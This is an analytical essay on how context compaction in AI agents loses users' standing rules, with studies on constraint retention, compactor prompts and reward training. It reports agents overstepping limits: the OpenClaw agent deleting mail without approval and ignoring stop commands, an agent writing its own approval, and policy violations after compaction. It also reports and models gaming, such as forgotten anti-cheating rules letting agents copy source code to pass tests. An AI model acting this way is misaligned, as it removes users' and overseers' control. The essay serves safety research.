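In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to her post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent started deleting her old mail. Yue's screenshots show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it continued.

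The explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records it as her report. It may be incomplete, because a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored new commands to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and said she might have missed something.

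Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of the incident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and had tools for listing, reading and deleting the 460 emails in an inbox. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to delete anything without approval. The scaffold compacted the context into a summary once, when it reached 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion. The researchers continued from each of 20 summaries with five different phrasings of these messages, for a total of 100 sessions.

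The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It deleted emails in only 13 when the scripted user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, with the same summary and inbox.

Only 5 of the 20 summaries still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that started from a summary without it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that started from a summary with it (8%). Those percentages depend on very few summaries, and the 100 sessions without a deletion before compaction come from only 20 separate runs. The comparison with sessions where the rule was restated is more convincing, because that reminder is the only difference between the two sets.

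The 13 remaining failures suggest that some summaries had damaged the goal as well as the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. A reminder not to act then contradicts the goal in the summary. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote something like an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same turn.

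### How often side constraints survive

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and added each one to the first user message of long histories of tool use, web research and ordinary chat. They used GPT-5.4 to check whether the summary still contained the constraint, and its labels matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries that the annotator also checked. The table gives the percentage of constraints that survived one compaction. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini.

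| Compactor and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The study's best-known number is its overall average of 17%, which includes two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual tokens. Both lost practically every constraint. Without them, the open-weight models average 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which compactors are tested. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

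Retention depended heavily on the prompt. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's default prompt has none. The heading helped a lot with tool use and research but not with chat, where each history joined about 128 separate conversations. A constraint stated in one sentence at the start of such a history is easy to overlook, and a human reader might also doubt that it still applied. Wang and colleagues then added to Anthropic's prompt an explicit request to preserve every standing constraint, which raised retention on the chats from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3.

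Retention reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens of tool use and fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000. The summaries grew much less than the histories. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 672 tokens about the short histories and 857 about the long ones. Neither prompt sets a token limit, and a side constraint takes up perhaps 20 tokens, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

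Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared in the history. With the Pi prompt and tool use, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints from the first user message, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. When they halved the length of the histories, retention from the first message rose to 59%, while retention from the last message hardly changed.

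Users can make their constraints more likely to be kept by wording them more strictly. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded constraints in the tool-use histories. It kept 18.5% when they were stated to apply for the rest of the session, 22% when they were labeled as important, and 24% when both were done. Repeating a constraint also helped, but repetitions beyond about 30 made little difference.

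A constraint can survive in a summary without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers also measured compliance. After each compaction they asked gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible responses, one of which broke the constraint. They then computed

effective retention = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_best − c_none)

where c_summary is the compliance rate with the summary, c_none is the rate with the full history but no constraint, and c_best is the rate when the constraint comes right after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt and tool use, the three rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, which gives an effective retention of 28%. Subtracting c_none matters because a model that always chose the more cautious response would comply with many constraints it had never seen.

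In the same setting, compliance was only 65.1% when the model had the full history, including the constraint. The same formula gives an effective retention of 36%, not much better than with the summary. Much of the constraint's influence had therefore been lost before any compaction. A compactor that minimized policy divergence would have preserved this low compliance too.

### Steady scores and missing rules

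Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on much longer tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all of which now have successors. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs without their source code, and trained small language models. The researchers tested plain self-summarization, the saved history file described earlier, and the deletion of old tool results. They also tried removing the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary, and having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary.

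None of the alternatives beat plain self-summarization. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 also made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above. Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

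Some of the strategies that discard more lowered scores substantially. Removing earlier reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but had no such effect on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The drop is consistent with the idea that reasons are worth keeping, since an agent's files show what it did but often not why. Summaries by Haiku also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus did about as well as before. These PaperBench scores again come from only a few runs.

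Rules disappeared from the agents' summaries without any visible effect on the scores. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs, the first user message forbids copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. The scaffold discards that message at the first compaction, so the rules survive only if the summary contains them. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. This difference between models probably explains part of the increase over time, because GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often than Opus and so contributed more of the late summaries.

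Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are "compaction-friendly". The goal is fixed and the work is on disk, so an agent can recover most of what a summary omits by reading its own files, but not a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions between users and agents. A language model extracted 269 instructions that still applied when compaction took place, and judged that the next summary preserved 81% of them. (A second judge from another company put it at about 75%.) The losses were very uneven:

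- Feature requirements, about what to build: 6% lost
- Process instructions, about how to work: 36% lost
- Scope exclusions, about what to leave alone: 37% lost

Instructions about how to work or what to leave alone were about six times as likely to disappear as feature requirements. Someone reading the finished code can tell that a button should be blue, but not that the agent was supposed to pause for review before each commit.

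The 81% is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%, partly because over a third of the 269 instructions were feature requirements, which aren't side constraints in their sense. But the summaries also kept more than 60% of the process instructions and exclusions. Other possible reasons for the gap are that these sessions came from Claude Code, which uses different models and prompts, and that some users may have given their instructions shortly before compaction. Compactors don't always keep real coding instructions this well. When Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, no compactor they tested kept more than 29%.

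### From a missing rule to a broken one

Losing a rule does no harm until the agent has an occasion to break it, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) created one in every session. Seven models from seven companies first received a policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would violate it. No model broke the policy while it was still in context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The rate rose from 0% to 50% for policies specific to one organization, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, since models tend to refuse those requests anyway.

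Chen's summaries had a tight word limit, so the figures are probably near the high end. Salle and colleagues measured how often agents broke rules when nobody had set up a temptation to do so. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped instructions that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences could be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule, it usually did so before its first compaction, so forgetting can't have caused those violations.

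The results are compatible. Half of the dropped instructions in the coding sessions never came up again, and a benchmark in which the rules rarely apply will show little harm from losing them, even if each violation would be serious.

### Weights, limits and protected stores

There are three ways to preserve constraints better during compaction. The compactor can give them more weight in a single loss function or treat them as a separate limit, or the scaffold can store them outside the summary.

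Let D_task be the average loss from errors about the task and D_con the average error rate for the constraints. A single loss function with a weight w leads to the problem

minimize D_task + w D_con, with the rate at most R

and a separate limit leads to

minimize D_task, with the rate at most R and D_con at most ε

Niu and colleagues describe the same choice in image compression, where the second quantity is realism. Information theorists usually limit each quantity separately, while people who train models usually use a weighted sum of the two losses. Adding a second limit can raise the rate that a given quality requires, but never lowers it.

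The four-facts example shows how limiting the error rate for one fact can make the agent remember others less accurately. In the version where the agent seldom needed the approval rule, the rule had a weight of 2, compared with 9 for the failing test and 3 for the library version. With the best two-bit memory, the agent got the rule wrong 15% of the time. Suppose the user requires an error rate of at most 1% for the rule. Storing the rule then takes 0.92 bits, leaving 1.08 for the test and the library version. The agent misremembers the test 2.3% of the time instead of 0.05%, and the library version 22% of the time instead of 7%. Its expected loss on the task rises from 0.22 points to 0.87.

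Raising the rule's weight from 2 to about 11 would produce the same memory as limiting its error rate to 1%. In general, any limit that the budget can meet has a weight that produces the same result. The two approaches give different results when the budget changes. If the budget shrinks to one bit and the weight stays at 11, the rule's error rate rises to 10% and the agent misremembers the test 14% of the time. With the limit, the rule's error rate stays at 1%, but the agent misremembers the test 34% of the time.

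If the budget falls below 0.92 bits, no memory can meet the limit. The scaffold then has a reason to allow more space or to stop and ask the user. A compactor that minimizes a weighted loss gives no such warning, because a weighted loss always has a best solution, even when that solution is a bad summary.

When there are many rules to preserve, each important one needs its own error limit, in addition to any limit on the average. If a user has given 20 rules and the average error can be up to 5%, a compactor can forget the same rule every time and still meet the limit by remembering the other 19.

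Nobody can calculate such error rates for a real summary, but a scaffold can approximate a limit on them by checking the summary against a list of rules and rejecting it if any are missing. Since the scaffold needs the list for this check, it can instead attach the list to the summary as a protected store. If the stored text S takes up |S| tokens, the summary gets the remaining B − |S| tokens of the budget, and the compactor can't trade off a rule against other content.

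The simplest version keeps the original request. Jiang and colleagues retain the task prompt after every compaction, followed by the new summary and the agent's latest step. This protects rules in the prompt, but not rules the user adds later. Yang and colleagues keep all the user's messages. Standing instructions outside the conversation are usually safe too. In a test with three models, Chen found that violations didn't increase when the policy was in the system message, which scaffolds normally preserve, but rose by 50 points when it was in a user message.

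Wang and colleagues keep only the constraints. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and checks for an instruction that would still apply several turns later, even after an unrelated question. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the scaffold attaches to every summary. The list contained 90% of the constraints in the chats, 94% in the tool-use histories and 95% in the research histories. Compliance was about 54% with the summary alone, 59% to 71% with the full history, and 93% to 96% with the list attached to the summary.

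The extractor does so well because its job is much narrower than a compactor's. It processes one message at a time, soon after the user wrote it, and the rules don't compete with other content for space. They also take up little space, since fifty rules of 20 tokens each come to 1,000 tokens. But the extractor can still miss rules. It did worst on limits to actions, retaining 88%, and those are often the most serious ones to forget. Retention also doesn't penalize keeping too much, so an extractor that copied every user message would score 100% while filling the list with instructions that expired long ago.

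### Rules that have expired

Suppose a user writes "Don't delete anything until I've checked the backup", and an hour later, "The backup is fine, go ahead". The first message belongs on the list. The second is an instruction for the current task, which Wang and colleagues tell their extractor to ignore. The extractor can only add entries, so the prohibition would stay on the list after the user had lifted it, even though Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as ending when the user revokes it.

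An agent with a stale prohibition might ask for permission it already has or refuse to finish the job. A stale permission is worse, because if the user once wrote "Don't ask me to confirm, just do it" about some temporary files, the agent could later treat that sentence as permission to delete something valuable. Yue's suspicion about leftover instructions to be proactive concerns this risk. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that once facts reversed, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory, whereas revoking contradicted entries maintained accuracy.

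Rules can also contradict each other. Among the 15 constraints that Wang and colleagues wrote, one tells the assistant never to ask for confirmation before running commands, and another tells it always to wait for approval. They tested each rule separately, but a real user might easily give both in one week. The agent would then have to guess whether the later rule replaced the earlier one or each applied to a different project.

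A summary handles these cases better in principle, because the compactor sees the whole conversation and can leave out whatever the user has withdrawn. A protected store needs a procedure for changing and removing entries, and that procedure can also make mistakes. Wrongly removing a prohibition has the same effect as losing it in a summary. One cautious design would let a model add rules freely but require the user's confirmation before it removes any that limit what the agent may do.

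Storing the reason with the rule would make it easier to tell when the rule has expired. In the project from *Facts as First Class Objects*, the team has to use Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 because the client hasn't upgraded yet. An agent that stores this reason can check whether the client has upgraded, instead of having to either follow the rule forever or risk dropping it too soon.

### When the summary becomes the standard

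Long sessions add a further difficulty, because each compactor works from the previous summary. If hₖ stands for the events since the last compaction, the k-th summary is

zₖ = C(zₖ₋₁, hₖ)

The compactor needs the goal and the rules to decide what matters, and it has to find them in zₖ₋₁ and hₖ. If the previous summary omitted the rule about deletions and nobody has mentioned it since, the compactor has no basis for giving weight to that rule or anything connected with it. It may then drop the note that the user hasn't yet approved a list of files, because without the rule the note looks trivial and omitting it doesn't count as a loss by the compactor's standard.

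An agent's memory stores the goal, which is part of the distortion measure, so an error in the stored goal changes how the next compactor weighs every other error. Ordinary rate-distortion theory avoids this problem because its distortion measure stays fixed. In the inbox session where "suggest deletions" had become "delete promotional mail", a second compactor would have read the new version as the user's request and could reasonably have treated the emails still in the inbox as unfinished work.

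*Facts as First Class Objects* illustrates how losses build up in a project with 20 unusual constraints, each stated once in an 88-turn conversation. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the constraints survived, after two rounds 62%, and after three 46%. Comparing the third summary only with the second would suggest that 74% had survived, even though more than half of the original constraints were gone. The model gave no sign of uncertainty about the missing constraints and returned to common defaults. Compression also grew from 9-fold to 31-fold over the three rounds, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeated summarizing from that of heavier compression.

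A rule's position may make this worse. A rule that survives compaction moves into the summary at the start of the new context, as far as possible from the next request for a summary. Rules in that position were the ones gpt-oss-120b lost most. But a rule under a clear heading in a summary may be easier to notice than one in an old message.

Restating a rule helps preserve it, though an agent can restate only the rules it still has. In some of the GitHub sessions that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent repeated a constraint as it worked, which put a fresh copy near the end of the history. As a result, even the method that keeps only the last five turns retained 17.5% of the constraints there, compared with almost none in the other settings.

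A protected store breaks the cycle because it gives every compactor the user's own words as well as the last summary. Anyone who audits the agent also needs to compare the latest summary with the user's original request and every rule the user later added or withdrew.

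## Where a working compactor's loss function comes from

Few developers write down a distortion measure for their compactor. Jiang and colleagues did when they trained an agent to act after compaction as it would have with its full history. SUMONE also has one, which scores how much hidden text a summary helps to recover. What most other working compactors keep depends on a prompt, the reward used in training, a quick estimate of what matters, or the benchmark that developers used to choose between methods.

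### Prompts as specifications

The programmer badlogic (2025) collected the prompts of several coding agents in *Context Compaction Research* while planning a prompt for Pi. *Four-Layer Compression*, an unofficial analysis of Claude Code, lists the nine sections that Claude Code's summaries should have. The table compares two of the prompts badlogic collected with Claude Code's prompt and Anthropic's default prompt for the January 2026 version of its service. The last column gives the measure that each prompt comes closest to.

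| Prompt | What to keep | The user's rules | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic default | State, next steps, lessons learned | Not mentioned | Decision loss, with solving the task as the reward |
| OpenAI's Codex | Progress, decisions, remaining steps, critical data | Part of one item in four | Decision loss for the next model |
| OpenCode | Work done and under way, files, next steps, reasons for decisions | One item in six | Decision loss, plus some constraints |
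| Claude Code | The request, full code snippets, errors, all user messages, pending work | Covered by the user messages | Fidelity to the record |

The first three prompts describe what a model would need to finish the job, so an omission is bad if it delays or blocks the work. Claude Code's prompt also calls for every user message and for code in full, whether or not the agent will need them. Codex keeps some user messages without relying on the prompt, by copying up to 20,000 tokens of the most recent ones word for word into the new context.

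None of the four specifies which omissions are worse than others. A longer prompt by Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, comes closest. Navid lists constraints and promises to the user among the things to keep, and tells the model, when in doubt, to include whatever would prevent "duplicate work or repeated mistakes". Codex likewise places a note before each summary telling the next model to avoid duplicating work. In both cases, the developers singled out wasted effort as the loss.

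Navid's demonstration shows how a model fills in the rest. An agent works through five customer-support tickets and compacts twice, using Anthropic's default summarizer. The first summary gives one customer's invalid tracking number and records the agent's offer to pass on a new delivery address for another customer. The second summary omits the number and the offer but still lists both tickets as complete. The agent doesn't need either detail to empty the queue, but it would need the offer if that customer wrote back about the address.

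Some of these prompts probably share an origin. The default prompt in UK AISI's Inspect covers the same five topics as Navid's, in the same order: task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. badlogic based the draft for Pi on other agents' prompts. A priority can therefore spread between systems without anyone having tested it.

When developers do tune a prompt, they use their own judgment to measure the loss. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* advises them to test the prompt on records of complex agent runs, first making sure that the summary captures everything relevant and then cutting what is superfluous. In rate-distortion terms, they begin with a high loss for omissions and no penalty for length, then add the penalty. Whoever reads the records decides what is relevant. Anthropic also recommends writing a new prompt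 when the default summary omits something that a later turn needs. Developers will mostly notice such an omission when it makes a later turn fail, but a forgotten prohibition may not cause a failure.

Replacing a prompt can also remove priorities by accident. Anthropic's sample replacement reads, in full, "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." Custom instructions replace the default completely, so a developer who copied that sentence would lose the default's request for next steps. Inspect avoids this by inserting additional instructions into its existing prompt.

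Codex users may be unable to set the priorities for what a summary keeps. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), a practitioner's guide, Codex ignores a custom prompt when it runs on OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI's servers then do the summarizing. OpenAI also encrypts these summaries, which *Context Compaction Deep Dive* (2026) explains partly as a protection against tampering, so users cannot infer the priorities from them.

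### How a final reward reaches a summary

Reinforcement learning can give a compactor priorities without anyone describing a good summary. The agent attempts the same task several times, compacting as it goes, and a grader scores only the finished work. The training program then calculates

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all the attempts

and applies that number to every token the model wrote during the attempt, including the summaries. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed, and success scores 1 and failure 0. Every summary in a successful attempt then gets +0.625, and every summary in a failed attempt gets −0.375. Over many tasks, the kinds of summary that tend to precede success become more common.

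*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen et al., 2025) trained models this way to answer questions about long documents. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each chunk. At the end, it answers using only the question and the memory. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and every rewrite of the memory gets the same credit as the answer.

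The trained 14-billion-parameter model answered 80% of questions correctly when the documents were 7,000 tokens long and 71% when they were 3.5 million tokens long, which requires rewriting the memory about 700 times. A version of the same base model with a million-token window and no such memory fell from 60% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. Both models come from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024, and current models use long contexts much better. The same chunk-by-chunk procedure helped even without the training, but accuracy still dropped a lot as documents got longer.

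The model also learned to keep old information. Yu and colleagues put one group of key facts at the start of a document and another at the end, so that the first group had to survive every rewrite. On average, accuracy was no lower than when the facts were in random places. The untrained compactors in the previous section often lost instructions from the start of a history, so training can probably correct this weakness, provided the reward depends on early information.

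But the reward in MemAgent depends only on the answer to one question, and the model is given that question while it reads. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for keeping information that is irrelevant to the question. The reward is also the same whether the memory contained the answer or the model guessed correctly.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on longer tasks that span a chain of contexts linked by summaries. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a 2026 post on the company's blog, Cassano and Rush explain that the final reward applies to every token in the chain. They compared the trained model with a carefully tuned prompt of thousands of tokens and nearly a dozen sections. Composer's own prompt contained little more than a request to summarize the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for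 the tuned prompt, and compaction lowered its score on Cursor's internal benchmark by half as much.

Composer's priorities are therefore in the model's weights. Its prompt reveals almost nothing about them, so one can only study its summaries. Cassano and Rush print one from a task, which the model eventually solved, to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. It covers the goal, the code written, errors and their fixes, what is still broken, and file locations. It also records that the agent had rewritten the memory system of vm.js, the simulator the user supplied. The part of the request quoted in the post neither allows nor forbids this change, and the summary doesn't mention whether it was allowed. If the user had wanted the simulator left alone, the agent could not have learned from the summary that it should undo the change.

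Cassano and Rush don't say how Cursor calculates the reward. If it is based on whether the finished code works, it doesn't measure how the agent produced that code.

ReSum, a 2025 system for web research, separates writing summaries from using them. According to Salle and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned one model to write the summaries and used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to reason from them. The reward can make the agent better at working around omissions without making the summarizer less likely to omit things, because what the summaries contain depends on the fine-tuning.

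Training on task success has also been used for released models. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that it raised GLM-4.5-Air's score by 7.0 points to 66.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by 3.1 points to 24.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The method was then used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

### What the reward can't teach

Even when a piece of information affects the final score, the score is a noisy measure of its value. Jiang and colleagues point out that the effect of one summary depends on all the actions and compactions that follow. Suppose keeping a certain fact raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Distinguishing that effect from luck would take about 800 attempts with the fact and 800 without it. A poor summary in a successful attempt also gets the same credit as a good one.

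More attempts don't help the compactor learn whether to keep information that doesn't affect the score. If a user's rule makes no difference to whether the tests pass, summaries with and without it have the same average advantage, so training favors neither. Keeping a rule can also lower the score. An agent that remembers to ask for approval may wait for an answer that never comes in training, while an agent that has forgotten the rule finishes the job. The reward then trains the compactor to leave the rule out.

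The measure that Jiang and colleagues added scores each summary separately, but their formula doesn't penalize length. Adding only the part that rewards summaries increased their average length from 1,146 to 1,788 tokens on web research, but slightly shortened them on software tasks. Without a penalty on rate, lengthening summaries is an easy way to reduce distortion.

The formula also has a weight, λ, that sets how much preserving behavior counts relative to finishing the task. Jiang and colleagues chose λ separately for web research and software, using 100 validation tasks for each. So even with a written distortion measure, they used task results to decide how much it counted.

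### Cheap proxies

Some compactors use one of the quick proxies for distortion that Colaco and Lahjouji describe, rather than a prompt or a trained judgment. Each proxy estimates the harm of an omission differently.

Attention is the usual choice when the memory is a model's internal cache. As a language model processes each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token influences the result. Methods such as H2O and SnapKV add up these weights and delete the entries with the smallest totals, on the assumption that tokens the model has hardly used so far will matter little later. This often works while the task stays the same. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, attention during one turn predicted well which file and function names would be needed in the next.

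Attention is a misleading measure of importance when something becomes relevant for the first time. The agent may pay no attention to a rule about deletions until it is about to delete a file, and by then the compactor may have removed the rule. High attention can also be meaningless, because models give a lot of weight to the first few tokens of a text whatever they contain.

Token surprise is −log₂ of the probability a model assigns to each token as it reads the text. A token with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. LLMLingua, a method for shortening prompts, deletes low-scoring tokens because a reader can probably guess them. The score therefore estimates how hard the text would be to reconstruct. Like mutual information, it measures fidelity and doesn't reflect what happens if the reader guesses wrong.

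Recency is the easiest proxy to compute because it requires no model. Anthropic defends deleting old tool results by asking why an agent would need the raw output of a much earlier call. Usually it wouldn't, and it can often repeat the call. But a standing instruction still applies however old it is. Codex also relies on recency when it keeps user messages, since it retains only the most recent twenty thousand tokens of them. That is enough for hundreds of short messages, but one long pasted error log can push out everything the user wrote before it.

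The remaining proxy is a model's own judgment of salience, which every summarization prompt relies on. It is the only one of the four that can take the meaning of a rule into account. A model can recognize that "never delete anything without asking" matters even if nobody has mentioned deletion since. But Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and they write that constraints are needed "only to continue correctly". A model may also mistake repetition for importance, as described in the section on forecasting queries.

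Combining proxies doesn't necessarily help, because they can be wrong in the same way. If the user stated a rule once, long ago, in ordinary words, and the situation it covers hasn't come up yet, the rule scores low on recency and attention and only moderately on surprise, while a file that the agent is editing scores high on nearly everything.

### Selection by benchmark

Developers usually choose a prompt, a reward or a proxy by trying several and comparing scores. If a benchmark doesn't measure whether a summary preserves the user's rules, a method that drops them scores as well as one that keeps them. Developers may even reject the better method if it uses more tokens or makes the agent slower.

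The choice of benchmark can determine whether a compaction method appears to work. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-5 compacted its context as it worked. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few passages contain the answer, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

A test's setup can also make some failures impossible. In another 2025 study that Salle and colleagues discuss, Lindenbauer and colleagues found that agents solved as many software bugs with old tool outputs hidden as with the history summarized, at lower cost. Both methods kept the original task description in context throughout, so neither could lose the rules in it, and the comparison doesn't show which would preserve them better.

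A benchmark is least likely to reveal what a reward left out when both use the same kind of task. Yu and colleagues generated their main test with the same procedure as their first set of training questions. Jiang and colleagues trained on 300 BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested on 150 others. This is normal practice and shows that the models learned something general about such questions, but it can't show what information they learned to discard, because neither the training nor the test questions require it.

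An experiment's design can hide the problem further. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, Salle and colleagues excluded from their main results any runs that broke the rules. This keeps cheating from inflating the scores, but it also means that a compactor isn't penalized when its agents forget a rule and break it.

### When prompt, reward and benchmark disagree

The three would differ on ProgramBench. In their prompt, Salle and colleagues ask for lasting constraints, which include the task's rules against cheating, but the score is only the share of tests that the new program passes.

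With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted far fewer of the rules than the two GPT models did. Repeated compaction can't explain the whole difference, because both GPT models omitted more than one rule on average in their first summaries. Differences in training are the most likely reason, though the experiment can't show which part of training is responsible.

Suppose a developer used the ProgramBench score as a reward to train a compactor. Agents that remember the rules pass half the tests on average. Among agents that have forgotten them, one in ten downloads the original source and passes every test, while the rest pass half on average. The average score is 50% with the rules and 55% without them, so training favors summaries that omit the rules, even though the prompt instructs the compactor to include them. The developer could add a checker that gives a score of zero to any run it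 catches cheating, but with these numbers it would have to catch more than half of the cheating runs before training favored keeping the rules.

Which influence is stronger depends on the stage. When a finished model writes a summary, the prompt can still matter considerably. Wang and colleagues found that explicitly asking for standing constraints greatly raised retention in long chats. The summaries still omitted most of the constraints, so habits from training had the stronger influence on those.

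During training, the reward is likely to override the prompt, because it changes how the model responds to the prompt. As development continues, the benchmark is likely to override both. Developers keep the prompts and rewards that score well and replace the others, so they may drop an instruction to preserve the user's rules unless losing a rule lowers the score.

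## Whether a loss function shows what an agent values

Suppose an auditor infers a compactor's loss function from its summaries and finds that forgetting a file name has ten times the weight of forgetting the user's rule about deletions. The auditor might conclude that the agent cares more about file names than about what the user wants. The reasoning would go like this:

1. A limited budget forces the compactor to rank the contents of the history.
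2. The ranking reflects the weights it gives to different kinds of error.
3. The agent acts on what the compactor kept, so these weights steer its conduct as preferences would.
4. The loss function therefore encodes what the agent values.

"Value" can mean three things here. A system values something in a functional sense if a weight on it regularly shapes what the system does, as a preference does in a person. An endorsed aim is one the agent would stand by if someone pointed out the trade-off. A designer's aim is what the developer wanted from the system, regardless of what the system does.

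An agent can produce a ranking without having values, for example by sorting tool results by age. The claims about weights and conduct require values only in the functional sense. But most people would take the conclusion, that a loss function shows what an agent values, to be about an aim the agent endorses, and none of the premises is about such an aim. If the weights came from a developer's prompt, the conclusion might be true only of the developer's aim.

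### Whether a budget forces a ranking

In the tests of side constraints described earlier, the compactor had room to spare, so it could keep the rule without giving up anything else. One can reply that a compactor that stops before filling its space behaves as if length carried a penalty, like the human memory in van den Berg and Ma's model, and leaves out whatever it treats as worth less than the penalty for including it.

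Deliberately shrinking the budget gives better evidence. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 summarize clinical-trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers checked which questions each summary could answer. For the trials, the study's purpose and the condition treated often appeared even in ten-word summaries, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Longer summaries largely added to what the shorter ones contained, as one would expect if a compactor ranks information in a fairly stable order.

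When a model repeated the task, its ranking of the questions had a correlation of 0.98 with the previous one. But averaging over many documents makes almost any method look stable, and even a baseline that picked sentences at random reached 0.92. A stricter comparison checked whether two summaries of the same document contained the same individual claims. Agreement was about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

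### Many aims fit the same behavior

Inferring weights from a ranking is harder. As shown earlier, every pattern of omissions is optimal under some loss function, so finding weights that fit is no evidence that the compactor has them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result that also covers agents that make mistakes. They studied AI systems that learn what people want by observing their behavior, but the mathematics applies equally to a compactor.

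They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores its actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior π and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

A compactor that drops the rule about deletions could be any of three kinds, all of which would write the same summaries. It might be skilled and give the rule little weight. It might give the rule great weight but be bad at finding rules in long histories. Or it might have exactly the opposite aims from the first kind and always choose the summary that serves them worst.

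Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not reliably identify its values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little extra code, so a sensible account of an agent is hardly simpler than one that gives it the opposite values.

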